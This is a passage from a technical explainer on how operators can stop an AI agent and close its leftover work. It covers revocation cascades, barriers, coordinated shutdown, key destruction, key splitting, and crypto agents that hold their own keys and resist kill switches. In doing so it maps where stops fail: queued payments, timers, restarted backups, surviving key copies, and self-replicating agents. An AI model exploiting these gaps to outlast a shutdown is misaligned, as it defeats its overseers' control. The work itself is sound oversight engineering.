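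The most obvious objection is tampering, since an owner with physical access has plenty of time to work on a chip, and anyone who can forge licences can keep it running. The 2024 paper replies that attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This difficulty is a reasonable defence against a large unlicensed training run, but less so against an agent, which may need only a few chips.

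Misuse is harder to rule out by technical means. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists governments' ability to halt chips after they are sold, for instance under new export rules, as a benefit. A buyer will see this as permanent dependence on a foreign government's goodwill. But the 2024 paper suggests that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

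Chip licences involve the same trade-off between surviving outages and stopping quickly. If a licence covers a week at full speed and the operator renews it after six days, the chip can keep running through a one-day outage, but it can also run for up to a week after a decision to refuse renewal. Chip licensing may therefore suit a regulator who wants to limit a whole data centre, but it is a poor way to stop one agent.

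### Jobs that outlast their permission

A lease can stop an action only if something checks the lease before the action runs. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a job that sends 600 payments, one per second, and the officer withdraws its 60-second permission after the first 100. The other 500 payments all go through if the payment service checks the permission only when the job starts, but at most 65 of them do if it checks before each payment.

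Connections can stay open after the certificate used to set them up expires or is revoked. According to Agent Harbor's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Deployment Guide*, which covers software for running agents, they continue until somebody closes them. A service can avoid this problem by checking the agent's permission on each request.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol from the company ChainIT that requires fresh evidence whenever somebody relies on an agent's authority, such as when a session begins or renews, or when a payment starts. The maximum age of the evidence depends on the risk. Short-lived permissions limit the damage from a missed revocation but don't replace the check for fresh evidence.

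Zhu and Wang point out that some services check the token when the agent prepares an action but not when the service carries it out. The purchasing agent's queued payment works this way, so a lapsed permission doesn't stop it either.

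## Delegated and queued work after a stop

The purchasing agent's queued payment has survived every stop so far, because the payment service won't check the agent's authority again before 10:40.

A queued payment is only one kind of carrier. The table applies the kinds that Zhu and Wang list to the purchasing agent.

| Carrier | Example | What sets it off after the stop | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
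| Sub-agent | The program that compares suppliers' offers | Its own process carries on | Ending its authority as well as its process |
| Derived credential | A catalogue token that the agent obtained by presenting its first token | Any program that holds a copy | Cancellation by the issuer, or expiry |
| Queue entry | An order waiting on a supplier's server | The server reaches it | A fresh check of authority before the server processes it |
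| Timer | A job that reorders oil filters every Monday | The clock | Deleting the timer, and refusing any order it has already produced |
| Webhook | A web address that the supplier's system calls when brake pads arrive, which triggers an order | New stock | Removing the address from the supplier's system |
| Reservation | 40 brake pads that a supplier is holding for the agent | Somebody confirms the purchase | Releasing the reservation and refusing later confirmations |
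| Prepared transaction | A transfer that the bank has checked but not yet carried out | The final confirmation | The bank cancels the transfer or refuses the confirmation |

Timers and webhooks deserve the most attention because they create new work. An overlooked weekly timer places a new order every week, whereas an overlooked queue entry places only one.

Common messaging software can make delegated or queued work hard to find after a stop. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, examined GitHub, Kubernetes and two messaging systems, Kafka and NATS. In Kafka, which passes messages through servers called brokers, a request authorised before a revocation could still add a message after every broker in a fixed set had applied the revocation. NATS can report that no messages are stored or pending while a program that has already received one can still publish the next. Both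 messaging systems were working as their makers promise, so an operator can't expect a software update to fix this.

### Revoking along the chain

The obvious way to handle sub-agents is cascading revocation, in which revoking an agent's authority also revokes any authority it has delegated. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that this is necessary whenever sub-agents inherit their rights from the agent that assigns their tasks.

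A revocation can cascade to sub-agents without a message to each one. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a design in which each delegation adds a signed token to a chain. When an agent presents its token, the checking component works back through the chain to the original grant and checks at every step whether anyone has revoked that delegation, without relying on earlier results. If the officer revokes the purchasing agent's token, the sub-agent's next call fails, even if the officer didn't know that the sub-agent existed. This requires more lookups. With a chain of four tokens and two calls a second, the component makes eight checks a second.

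This works only while the checking component can receive revocation updates. For offline jobs, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording an expiry time and the longest acceptable revocation delay with each delegation. A delegated permission also must not outlast the permission it came from. Otherwise, an agent with a 60-second lease could give its sub-agent a 15-minute token, and the sub-agent would keep working for up to 14 minutes after the agent's lease expired.

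### Agents with more than one source of authority

A cascade gives the right result if every agent gets its authority from only one other agent. But companies often share specialised agents. Suppose the maintenance agent at the same company also uses the comparison agent, which passes foreign-language offers to a translation agent at another company. The officer withdraws only the delegation from the purchasing agent to the comparison agent. A cascade then cuts off both the comparison and translation agents, so the maintenance agent can no longer use them either.

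Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single delegation instead of an agent, a token or a whole branch. They treat delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from one or more trusted roots, here the company. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root:

agents that lose authority = agents reachable before − agents reachable after removing the delegation

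In the example, the comparison and translation agents are still reachable through the maintenance agent, so no downstream agent loses authority. This is correct, but the comparison agent must no longer accept work from the purchasing agent.

Cascades can also revoke too little. If the maintenance agent didn't exist, the comparison and translation agents should both lose their authority. But the translation agent runs elsewhere, so the company's records may not include it. A cascade through those records would then revoke only the comparison agent's authority.

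Withdrawing several delegations at once causes a further problem. If the officer withdraws the delegations from both the purchasing agent and the maintenance agent, any agent that relied on just those two paths loses its authority. Software that works out each withdrawal separately misses this loss because it treats the other path as still open. When Liu and colleagues tested this on 39,991 sets of delegations in random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Random graphs are weak evidence of how often this happens in companies, but officers are most likely to withdraw several delegations together during an incident.

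A more realistic test of VERA used 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times on LangGraph. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent. The test then calculated the result of withdrawing 1,960 delegations. A full cascade cut off exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. A cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49.0%, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation.

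VERA's rule was right every time by definition, because the same rule determined the right answer. The cascade figures depend on how often agents share helpers in workflows that the researchers designed. The researchers also examined 28 public LangGraph applications and found steps with more than one predecessor in 31 of 47 workflow graphs. However, those graphs record the order of steps, which doesn't always match who delegated to whom.

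In VERA, each organisation signs its delegations and revocations, so an outside service can check the result without asking a central authority. Checking a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second. This delay hardly matters because the check runs once per revocation, not on every call.

The rule assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If the comparison agent needed approval from both the purchasing and the maintenance agent, losing either approval should stop it, but VERA would keep it running. VERA also doesn't deliver revocations, so they can still get stuck on the way to a gateway, as in the tests of stages C0 to C5.

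### Limiting delegated authority in advance

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) instead sets limits in advance on what each agent can do, and gives no procedure for revoking a delegation.

A gateway keeps a signed record of the resources, types of action and data permitted in each session. When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the gateway narrows the record to what both the agent's permissions and the sub-agent's role allow. The record also sets limits on things such as further delegations, irreversible effects and computing costs. Whatever the parent agent has already used counts towards the sub-agent's limits. If a session allows five irreversible effects and the purchasing agent has used two, one of them for the queued payment, the sub-agent can cause at most three.

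This limits the damage if a stop misses the sub-agent. The gateway also refuses every action once the session's record has expired, or if it can't write to the audit log. Muruaga proves that an agent's reach never grows along a single chain of delegations, although it can stay the same if nobody tightens the limits. The proof doesn't cover parallel delegations, so if the purchasing agent starts two sub-agents at once, the gateway must also keep their combined use within the parent's remaining budget, as *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires.

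The limits hinder legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the completion rate of agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 8.6 percentage points under the gateway when a simulated person approved sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them. A company would face this loss every day, whereas a revocation would disrupt its work only when it needed one.

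| | Full cascade | VERA | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After a revocation | After a revocation | From the start of the session |
| Shared comparison agent | Loses all its authority | Keeps what it holds through the maintenance agent | Keeps working within its limits |
| Agent that the stop misses | Keeps its authority | Keeps its authority until the revocation reaches the services it uses | Can act until it reaches a limit or the record expires |
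| Queued payment | Leaves at 10:40 | Leaves at 10:40 | Leaves at 10:40, but counts towards the limit |

VERA and Bounded Agents work well together because VERA identifies who should lose authority and Bounded Agents limits the harm until that happens. Neither covers work that an agent has already sent to a queue or another service.

### Root-scoped quiescence

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a protocol for closing such work and proving that it is closed. The protocol applies to one root at a time. A root is an original grant of authority, such as the company's approval of the purchasing agent (root A) or of the maintenance agent (root B). Zhu and Wang call the protocol's goal root-scoped quiescence. Each root has a version number so services can distinguish work under a retired grant from work under a later one.

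Suppose the officer stops the purchasing agent at 10:06:

1. **Retire the root.** One entry in a permanent ledger retires version 1 of root A. The same entry fixes a list of all services where work under root A could cause effects, and a list of all messages that are already travelling between them.
2. **Block new grants.** From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, delegate, renew or extend any authority under version 1. Jobs that already hold such authority can still use it.
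3. **Fence each place where effects commit.** Each service on the list installs a barrier and refuses every later action under version 1. The services learn of the stop at different times, so some actions still get through. Each service issues a signed receipt for every such action it accepted before its barrier.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has its own number. For each one, the receiving side must show that it accepted the message into a job on its list, refused it at the barrier or let it expire.
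5. **Combine the certificates.** Each service signs a statement about its barrier, open jobs, receipts and messages. A coordinator checks that the statements all refer to the same ledger entry and together cover every service on the list.
6. **Give a verdict.** The answer is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The third step is the one that stops the work. It doesn't depend on synchronised clocks, because each service only has to check whether it accepted an action before or after its own barrier.

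The fourth step is necessary because two services can both correctly report no open work while an order is in transit between them. Counting messages wouldn't solve this, since one lost message and one duplicate produce the right total.

The verdict is "not quiescent" if there is proof that some work can still act, for instance an open reservation at a service without a barrier. Without such proof, the verdict is "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. It is "quiescent" only if every service has installed its barrier and every job and message is accounted for. A timeout never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

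### What happens to the queued payment

The verdict can be "quiescent" even though the queued payment leaves at 10:40. Zhu and Wang count an effect as committed once it needs no further authorisation. The payment service made its last check when it accepted the payment, so the payment was already committed by 10:06, and the certificate lists it with a receipt. The verdict is consistent with their definition, but an officer would be wrong to read "quiescent" as "no more money will leave".

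The receipt is still useful because it shows the officer at once that a payment is outstanding, while there are still more than 30 minutes to ask the payment service to withdraw it. A monthly standing order to the supplier couldn't pass in the same way, because the receipt must cover all the accepted effects and no further ones.

If the payment service checks the agent's authority again at 10:40, that check becomes the commit point. The barrier then blocks the payment, and the officer doesn't have to ask anyone to withdraw it. For companies that can choose how their payment service works, this second check is probably the simplest remedy in this section.

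### A worker with two roots

The protocol also has to handle shared agents. In Zhu and Wang's earlier case, where a remote worker can still complete a reservation, the worker has authority from both root A and root B, but the reservation and the queued message come from root A. In the running example, the comparison agent works for both the purchasing agent and the maintenance agent, and it is holding 40 brake pads for the purchasing agent.

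If the officer cuts off everything below root A, the comparison agent also loses its work for the maintenance agent, which revokes too much. Sparing the comparison agent because root B still authorises it revokes too little, since it can then pick up the queued message and buy the brake pads that the purchasing agent reserved. VERA would correctly find that the comparison agent keeps its authority, but it doesn't track the reservation.

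Zhu and Wang resolve this by recording which root each job actually uses. The comparison agent's work for the maintenance agent uses root B and continues. The reservation uses root A and must end, unless the company moves it to root B. The move requires a new authorisation decision under root B, not just a changed label, and covers only the same remaining operation. It happens in a single step, so the job never runs under both roots or neither.

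Some jobs need two roots at once, a case that VERA leaves out. If company policy required both agents' approval to buy the brake pads, root B alone wouldn't be enough, and retiring root A would end the job.

### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the protocol on 17 cases, and all produced the outcome they had specified in advance. The most informative cases compare different ways of stopping the same work. In these cases, a separate process had already scheduled an effect when the controller intervened. The process confirmed the cancellation, then attempted the effect anyway.

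| What the controller did | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the job | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Retired the root and cancelled the job, without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the root, installed a barrier and cancelled the job | 2 | Refused both times |
| As above, with a restart or an out-of-date program | 2 | Refused both times |

The second row is the most useful for operators. Retiring the root prevented new grants, but only the barrier stopped work that had already been scheduled.

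They also wrote a second program to check the records of each run. Its results matched all 17 outcomes, and it rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately altered. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints in the altered records, so the checker had to detect that the events themselves made no sense.

Zhu and Wang wrote the protocol, the test cases, the expected outcomes and the checker. The tests ran locally, without any outside service, and the "effects" were harmless entries in a file. The results show that the design works as intended on these cases, but not that a real payment service or message queue could supply the evidence it needs. The proofs are more general, but they assume that services report truthfully and that the list from the first step is complete. If the company forgets to list a supplier's server, the verdict can be "quiescent" while that server still accepts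 the agent's orders.

### Services that can't be queried or stopped

Some outside services give an operator no way to check what they are still doing. Suppose the purchasing agent has sent a request to a freight company whose booking system has no status query or cancel function. The system may have discarded the request, or it may still book a lorry at 11:00, and the officer cannot tell which until then.

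No method of analysing that evidence can establish whether the request is gone or the booking is still coming. Zhu and Wang prove this for any observer, including one that guesses at random. Concluding "stopped" would be wrong if the booking is still coming, so the only sound verdict is "indeterminate", and it may remain so indefinitely even if the request is gone.

A service can avoid this by offering at least one dependable way to settle the question:

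- a query that reveals all remaining work
- a barrier that blocks later actions
- a guaranteed expiry time
- an independent record of the final outcome

If the freight company guarantees that unprocessed requests lapse after one hour, the officer can wait for them to lapse. Otherwise, a request could still be processed even after an hour with no activity.

The cancel functions in MCP and A2A don't meet this standard by themselves, since the other side may acknowledge a cancel request and keep working. An agent that deals with many suppliers will therefore often leave at least one indeterminate job. Companies can reduce the number by checking what a service offers before they let an agent use it, and by keeping expensive or irreversible actions away from services that offer none of the four.

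After an indeterminate verdict, barriers at the other services keep blocking the agent's actions while the officer investigates the freight booking.

### Coordinated shutdown

Stopping an agent can also cause another program to start work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Companies have good reasons to set up such programs, such as replacing software that has crashed. Suppose the purchasing company has one that starts a backup agent after 60 seconds without a signal. If the officer kills the agent's process at 10:06, the backup loads the same instructions at 10:07 and orders the same wrong parts.

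This arrangement creates new work when a signal stops arriving, whereas a credential that needs a regular signal to stay valid would expire and end the agent's authority. An operator who doesn't know which of the two is in place can't tell whether cutting the agent's connection will help or make things worse.

Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, proposes coordinated shutdown for environments where developers test AI agents, but the same steps apply to a working agent:

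1. While the agent runs, the environment records all the work it starts or delegates, any scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The agent can't alter these records.
2. When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller looks up the related work.
3. The controller first disables anything that would start when the agent's signal stops. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.
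4. The controller ends running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work.
5. A separate verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.

The fourth step may have to cover more than the agent's own tasks. If the purchasing agent wrote "always order from supplier X" to a memory it shares with other agents, one of them may already have acted on it, and that work may need to stop too.

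The verifier shouldn't rely on the controller's report, because a controller can report success when a program hasn't carried out its command. In an emergency, the check comes after the stop so that it doesn't cause a delay. Lu notes that a positive result covers only the conditions the verifier checked.

Coordinated shutdown is less formal than Zhu and Wang's protocol. It doesn't number messages in transit or require signed statements from outside services, so it could miss an order travelling between two systems. But an operations team can turn its guidance on triggers and saved instructions into a checklist. Lu presents it as a design pattern and reports no tests.

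Both approaches depend on records that show which agent started each task. Without them, the officer has to choose between leaving a task running and stopping unrelated work along with it. In the purchasing company, stopping the task could mean halting all pending orders, including those from the maintenance agent.

Coordinated shutdown covers only activity that the operator still controls. The payment service belongs to another company, so the controller can ask it to withdraw the payment but can't force it to. If the request fails or arrives after 10:40, the purchasing company has to ask the supplier for its money back.

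## Destroying keys

Destroying every copy of a key works even at a service that never received the stop order, whereas revocations and barriers work only if the services an agent deals with enforce them.

The effect of erasing a key depends on the key's purpose. The table shows what happens when three of the purchasing agent's keys are erased at 10:06. The authentication key is the private key for the certificate that identifies the agent to its parts supplier.

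| Key | What the agent can no longer do | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Sign new payments | Payments it has already signed, including the queued one |
| Decryption key | Load its memory after a restart | Work by a harness that has already loaded the memory |
| Authentication key | Open new connections to the supplier | Connections that are already open |

### Signatures outlive the signing key

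Erasing the private key doesn't invalidate the signature on the queued payment or on any signed order not yet submitted. If the harness signed 20 payments at 10:05 and saved them to a file, any program that can read the file can submit them after the key is erased.

An expiry time in each order would limit this risk. If the payment service refuses orders more than ten minutes old, the 20 saved payments become useless at 10:15. Payments scheduled further ahead would need later expiry times, and would stay dangerous for longer. The company could also ask the payment service to stop accepting the agent's public key, but that is a revocation and again depends on the service.

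### Memory that is already open

Cloud services commonly encrypt a disk with a data key, and encrypt the data key with a second key that stays in a separate key service. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), this is the Key Management Service, or KMS. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains what happens when the second key becomes unusable:

1. A machine attaches the encrypted disk, and the key service decrypts the disk's data key.
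2. The machine's hardware keeps the data key and uses it for everything the machine reads or writes.
3. An operator disables the key in the key service. The machine keeps working, because it doesn't need that key while the disk is attached.
4. Someone detaches the disk, and the hardware discards the data key.
5. The next attempt to attach the disk fails, because the key service can no longer decrypt the data key.

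AWS also points out that a busy disk can go for months without needing the key service. If the purchasing agent's memory is on such a disk, the officer should disable the key before detaching the disk. Otherwise, the harness could reattach the disk while the key still works. Notes that the harness has already read stay in the machine's working memory until the process ends.

The same is true of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the company runs its own model from an encrypted file, destroying the file's key prevents the inference engine from loading the file again but doesn't affect a model the engine has already loaded.

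Some systems encrypt with a public key and decrypt with a private one. AWS warns that after the private key is destroyed, anyone with the public key can keep encrypting without getting an error. A harness that stored its notes this way would keep writing notes that nobody could read.

### Connections that are already open

After a key is destroyed, as after a revocation, somebody has to close the agent's open connections to the supplier, or the agent can keep ordering through them. Many servers also let a client resume a recent connection without proving again that it has the key. Any token the agent got with the key works until it expires.

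Destroying the key still has an advantage over revoking its certificate. A server that fails open may accept a revoked certificate when it can't check the certificate's status, but it won't accept a new login from an agent that has no key.

### The life of a key

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on handling keys from creation to destruction. Its *Recommendation for Key Management* distinguishes six states a key can be in. In the table, "protecting" data means signing or encrypting it, and "processing" means verifying or decrypting data that is already protected.

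| State | Permitted use | Example from the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | None yet | The hardware module has created the signing key, but the company hasn't approved it |
| Active | Protecting data, processing it, or both | The module signs payments |
| Suspended | No protecting for now, though the key can become active again | The officer puts the signing key on hold |
| Deactivated | No protecting, but some processing | Investigators can read the old memory, but nobody can add to it |
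| Compromised | No protecting, and processing only with great care | An outsider may have a copy of the key |
| Destroyed | None, though records about the key may remain | The module has erased the signing key |

This is the 2020 edition. Barker and Barker (2025) drafted a successor, which was open for comment until February 2026. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* advises organisations to follow the older edition until NIST finishes the new one.

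At 10:06, the officer only needs to suspend the signing key. Suspension prevents new signatures as effectively as destruction, and the officer can reverse it after a false alarm. But a suspended key still exists, and it is unusable only because the module rejects requests to use it. Suspension is therefore a policy-based stop that anyone who can change the module's settings can undo, whereas changing the settings cannot restore a destroyed key.

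### Waiting periods in the cloud

The large cloud companies don't let customers destroy most keys immediately, because a mistake could make a customer's data permanently unreadable. The table lists the waiting periods given in the documentation for AWS, Google Cloud (*Destroy and restore key versions* and *Key version states*) and Microsoft Azure. AWS has a separate service for keys used in card payments, with its own limits.

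| Service | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| AWS Payment Cryptography | 3 days | 180 days | 7 days |
| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 24 hours | 120 days | 30 days |
| Azure Key Vault | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Both AWS services may take up to 24 hours longer than the customer chose. Traces of a key can remain in Google's systems for another 45 days, so a key with the default wait may not be completely gone for 75 days. Azure customers can purge a key immediately unless they have turned on purge protection, which is off by default.

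An officer can't always shorten the wait before a key is destroyed during an incident. Google Cloud fixes the period when the customer creates the key, and Microsoft fixes it when the customer creates the vault that holds the keys. As an exception, Google allows import-only keys to have no wait.

None of this needs to delay stopping the agent. At AWS, a key becomes unusable almost as soon as someone schedules its deletion, but the deletion becomes irreversible only after a waiting period. During that period, anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion and make the key usable again, so the agent's account must not have that permission.

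The waiting period can help the officer find delegated work. AWS customers can set an alarm that goes off when a program tries to use a key scheduled for deletion. If a forgotten sub-agent tries to sign something, the alarm shows that it is still running. But the weekly job that reorders oil filters may take seven days to trigger the alarm, and a quarterly job may take three months, which is longer than AWS's maximum wait. Google recommends disabling a key before scheduling its destruction, and keeping it disabled until infrequent jobs like these have run. This is good advice for agents because their operators often don't know what work the agents have left running.

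### One copy is enough

A signature made with a copied key is identical in quality to one made with the original, and a copied decryption key opens the same files. Destruction therefore fails if a single usable copy survives. Suppose a company has six copies of a key and a 98% chance of erasing each one, independently of the others:

chance that no copy survives = 0.98⁶ = 88.6%

Even with such careful work, a copy survives in more than one case in ten.

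The cloud services' documentation shows where copies tend to survive:

- **Backups.** Customers can keep AWS keys in hardware modules of their own. AWS tries to erase a deleted key from those modules, but not from their backups, and modules restored from a backup may contain the key again.
- **Outside key managers.** Some customers keep the real key on another company's system. Deleting the entry at AWS has no effect on that key. Google can pass on the destruction request if it coordinates the outside key, but not if the customer manages the key by hand.
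- **Imported keys.** If the company created the key itself and uploaded it, it may still have the original.

The consequences of the last case depend on the type of key. AWS ties data encrypted with a symmetric key (one that both encrypts and decrypts) to that key's entry in its system, so a customer can't decrypt the data by uploading the same key under a new entry. Signing keys aren't tied to an entry in this way, so if the company imported the purchasing agent's signing key, anyone with the original file can sign payments without using AWS.

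If a copy of a signing or authentication key may have leaked, the company can still ask services to refuse the matching public key. This doesn't work for a decryption key, because decrypting a file doesn't involve another service. Anyone with the agent's encrypted memory and a copy of the decryption key can read the memory offline. To prevent that, the company would also have to delete every copy of the encrypted data.

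### Signing without giving the agent the key

A key is easier to destroy if nobody could copy it. The purchasing agent's hardware module, for example, never releases the signing key, so the officer only has to suspend or erase it there and in any backups of the module. According to AWS, keys in its service never leave the hardware modules unencrypted.

An enclave is a part of a processor that similarly isolates a whole program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the administrator. The processor can produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of which code is running inside. A key service can require this proof and release a key only to approved code.

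This gives the operator another way to stop an agent. If the company removes the agent's code from the approved list, the key service won't release the key the next time the agent starts. But an enclave that already has the key can keep using it, just as a machine can keep using an attached disk, so the operator has to shut down the enclave as well.

As with SPIRE's certificates, an attestation proves only that the expected code is running, not that the agent is ordering the right parts.

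### Erasing data by erasing its key

Overwriting a large memory takes time, and copies may exist on backup disks that nobody can reach quickly. Cryptographic erasure avoids both problems. The operator erases the key, which is usually only 16 or 32 bytes long, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once. Guessing a 16-byte key at a trillion attempts per second would take about five billion billion years on average.

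Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, give NIST's current guidance on erasing data, including this method. It depends on several conditions:

1. The encryption covered the data from the first time anyone wrote it to the disk, or someone has since rewritten all of it in encrypted form. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-88* lists this as a requirement of the previous edition.
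2. The encryption method is strong, and the product carries it out correctly. NIST says the new edition deals with how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation.
3. The operator destroys every copy of the key, including backups and copies left with a third party.
4. The operator also destroys related keys, according to BitRaser, which sells erasure software. These include any key that encrypts the data key and any secret from which someone could compute it again.
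5. The operator records what was erased and how.

The first condition is easy to miss. If the purchasing agent's harness stored notes unencrypted during a trial week, fragments of those notes may remain on the disk after the key is destroyed. The fourth condition matters if the company computed the memory key from a password, because anyone who remembers the password can compute the key again.

Destroying the key also doesn't erase copies outside the encrypted memory. The harness puts notes into its prompts, so the company that runs the model may have stored some of those notes. If the agent's logs use the same key as its memory, destroying the key makes the logs unreadable too.

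Cryptographic erasure mainly prevents an agent from being restored from its saved memory. It doesn't affect the running harness, but a backup agent that tried to load the same memory at 10:07 would fail.

### Splitting a key among several people

A company may want a backup of the memory key without letting any one employee use it. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to split a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, but any fewer reveal nothing about it.

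For a scheme that needs three of five shares, the company hides the key in a curve:

f(x) = key + a·x + b·x²

The numbers a and b are random, and the first holder gets f(1), the second f(2) and so on. Take a toy key of 7, with a = 3 and b = 2. The five shares are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, and the first three holders can recover the key directly:

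key = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two points aren't enough to find the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both. Real systems use only the remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key either.

If the holders lose three of the five shares, only two remain and nobody can rebuild the key. The same happens if three holders destroy their shares on purpose. In general, with n shares of which k are needed:

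shares that must disappear to destroy the key = n − k + 1

Suppose each holder is reachable with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least three is the sum of the chances of reaching exactly three, four and five:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 99.1%

The next table compares this with stricter and looser rules. The last column assumes each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share in a given period.

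| Shares needed to use the key | Chance of reaching enough holders to use it | Shares that must disappear to destroy it | Chance of reaching enough holders to destroy it | Chance of losing it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 3 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |

A rule that makes the key easier to destroy also makes it easier to lose. The figures are too optimistic if the holders work in the same building or take the same holidays. When holders deliberately destroy their shares, nobody can check whether one of them has kept a photo.

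Shares are also backups, so three holders who keep theirs can rebuild the memory key after the hardware module erases it. To destroy the key, the company has to erase it from the module and destroy three shares.

### A quorum to run and a quorum to stop

With Shamir's scheme, the machine that combines the shares ends up with the whole key and could keep it. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder's device computes part of a signature, and three parts together make a valid signature, so the whole key never exists in one place.

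The company could set a quorum to run, requiring three of five devices to take part in every payment. The agent can't pay if three devices refuse or break down, so the system fails closed. But to stop payments this way, an officer has to get three holders to refuse, and one of them may be unreachable.

The company can set a separate, much lower quorum for stopping the agent. If any one of the five holders can suspend it, the chance that at least one is reachable is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. But a lower quorum also causes more false alarms. If each holder wrongly stops the agent in 2% of months, the agent is wrongly stopped in almost 10% of months. If stopping it required three holders, three would have to make the same mistake in the same month, which would happen in less than 0.01% of months.

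The number of people needed to authorize a stop should depend on what the stop destroys. One person is enough for a suspension, since a mistaken one only delays some of the company's orders. If a key is destroyed by mistake, the company could lose the agent's whole memory, so it makes sense to require three people.

### Agents that hold their own keys

Some developers build agents whose keys no operator controls. These agents usually keep their money on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many independent computers. Whoever has the private key to a wallet can spend the money in it. If an agent creates that key inside an enclave, its developer may never see it. 0G, a project that was still running on a test network, claims that only the agent ever holds its key.

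Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people who work on such agents and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. One interviewee described an agent whose developer couldn't even get into its email account. The participants gave several reasons for wanting this:

- People who entrust money to an agent don't have to worry that its founder will sell the assets and disappear.
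- Depositors can get proof that the approved code is running and that nobody has tampered with it.
- The agent can carry out a group's decisions without waiting for a person to sign each transaction.
- Anyone can see the agent's payments on the ledger and compare them with what it was supposed to do.

The first two address a real problem, since investors in these projects often have little reason to trust the founders. But the enclave that keeps a dishonest founder away from the key also keeps out an honest operator who wants to stop the agent. Hu and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because a kill switch would put people back in control, which the design was meant to avoid. They list such agents as having no kill switch by default.

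The main objection is that protecting a program from interference doesn't make its decisions better. Language models make mistakes, and outsiders can feed them false information. In one experiment on Spore.fun, a platform for agents of this kind, people convinced an agent that it owned a token it didn't. Liability for the damage is also unclear. One interviewee assumed that his team was legally responsible for its agent because the team kept it running.

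Thirteen interviews, mostly with people who build these agents, can show why they build them, but not how often things go wrong.

### What can still be cut off

An agent with its own key usually depends on other people for nearly everything else:

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The company that runs the model | The key and the money, and perhaps access to another model |
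| A machine | The owner of the machine | The key, if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Data and online services | The companies that provide them | The key, the money and the ability to pay others |
| Money it can spend | Exchanges, and issuers that can freeze their own tokens | The key, which can still sign |

One interviewee expected most of today's agents to collapse without data feeds or online services. An agent that ran entirely on a blockchain would be "hard to stop without pausing the entire network", but the models normally run elsewhere. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly argues that owning a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because an operator can still shut down the servers it runs on.

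*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by how much they depend on a sponsor. An ordinary agent stops when its operator ends the process or revokes its credentials. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own model and server no longer needs a sponsor's money, but it still stops when the host shuts down its machine. If an agent could also start copies of itself with other hosts, shutdowns would work only if hosts removed copies faster than new ones appeared.

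As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no fully independent agent. One reason they gave was that agents struggle to earn a steady profit. That difficulty will lessen as models improve and become cheaper to run.

They also suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize such an agent's funds. No one can switch off a wallet on the blockchain itself, so this would work only for assets that an exchange or issuer controls. It is a policy-based stop, because the agent can still sign a transfer but the exchange or issuer refuses to honour it.

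If the only copy of the key is in the enclave's working memory, switching off the machine destroys the key, and the money in the wallet is permanently lost. In the design that Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* promotes, many computers manage the key together, so another machine could presumably restart the agent with the same wallet. An officer who doesn't know where the key is can't tell whether switching off the machine will pause the agent or destroy its assets. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that such an agent has shut down for good.

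Developers can build in a stop from the start. Spore.fun's servers stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This is far too slow for an emergency, and a harmful agent that makes money would keep running.

A better arrangement would give a group of people the power to freeze the agent but not to spend its money. One interviewee suggested a similar scheme, in which several people would have to sign to freeze an agent or approve an upgrade. Depositors would still be protected against theft, but they would have to trust the group not to freeze the agent without good reason. Developers who consider even that too much human control should at least keep the amount in the wallet small enough to lose.

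## Logs and evidence after a stop

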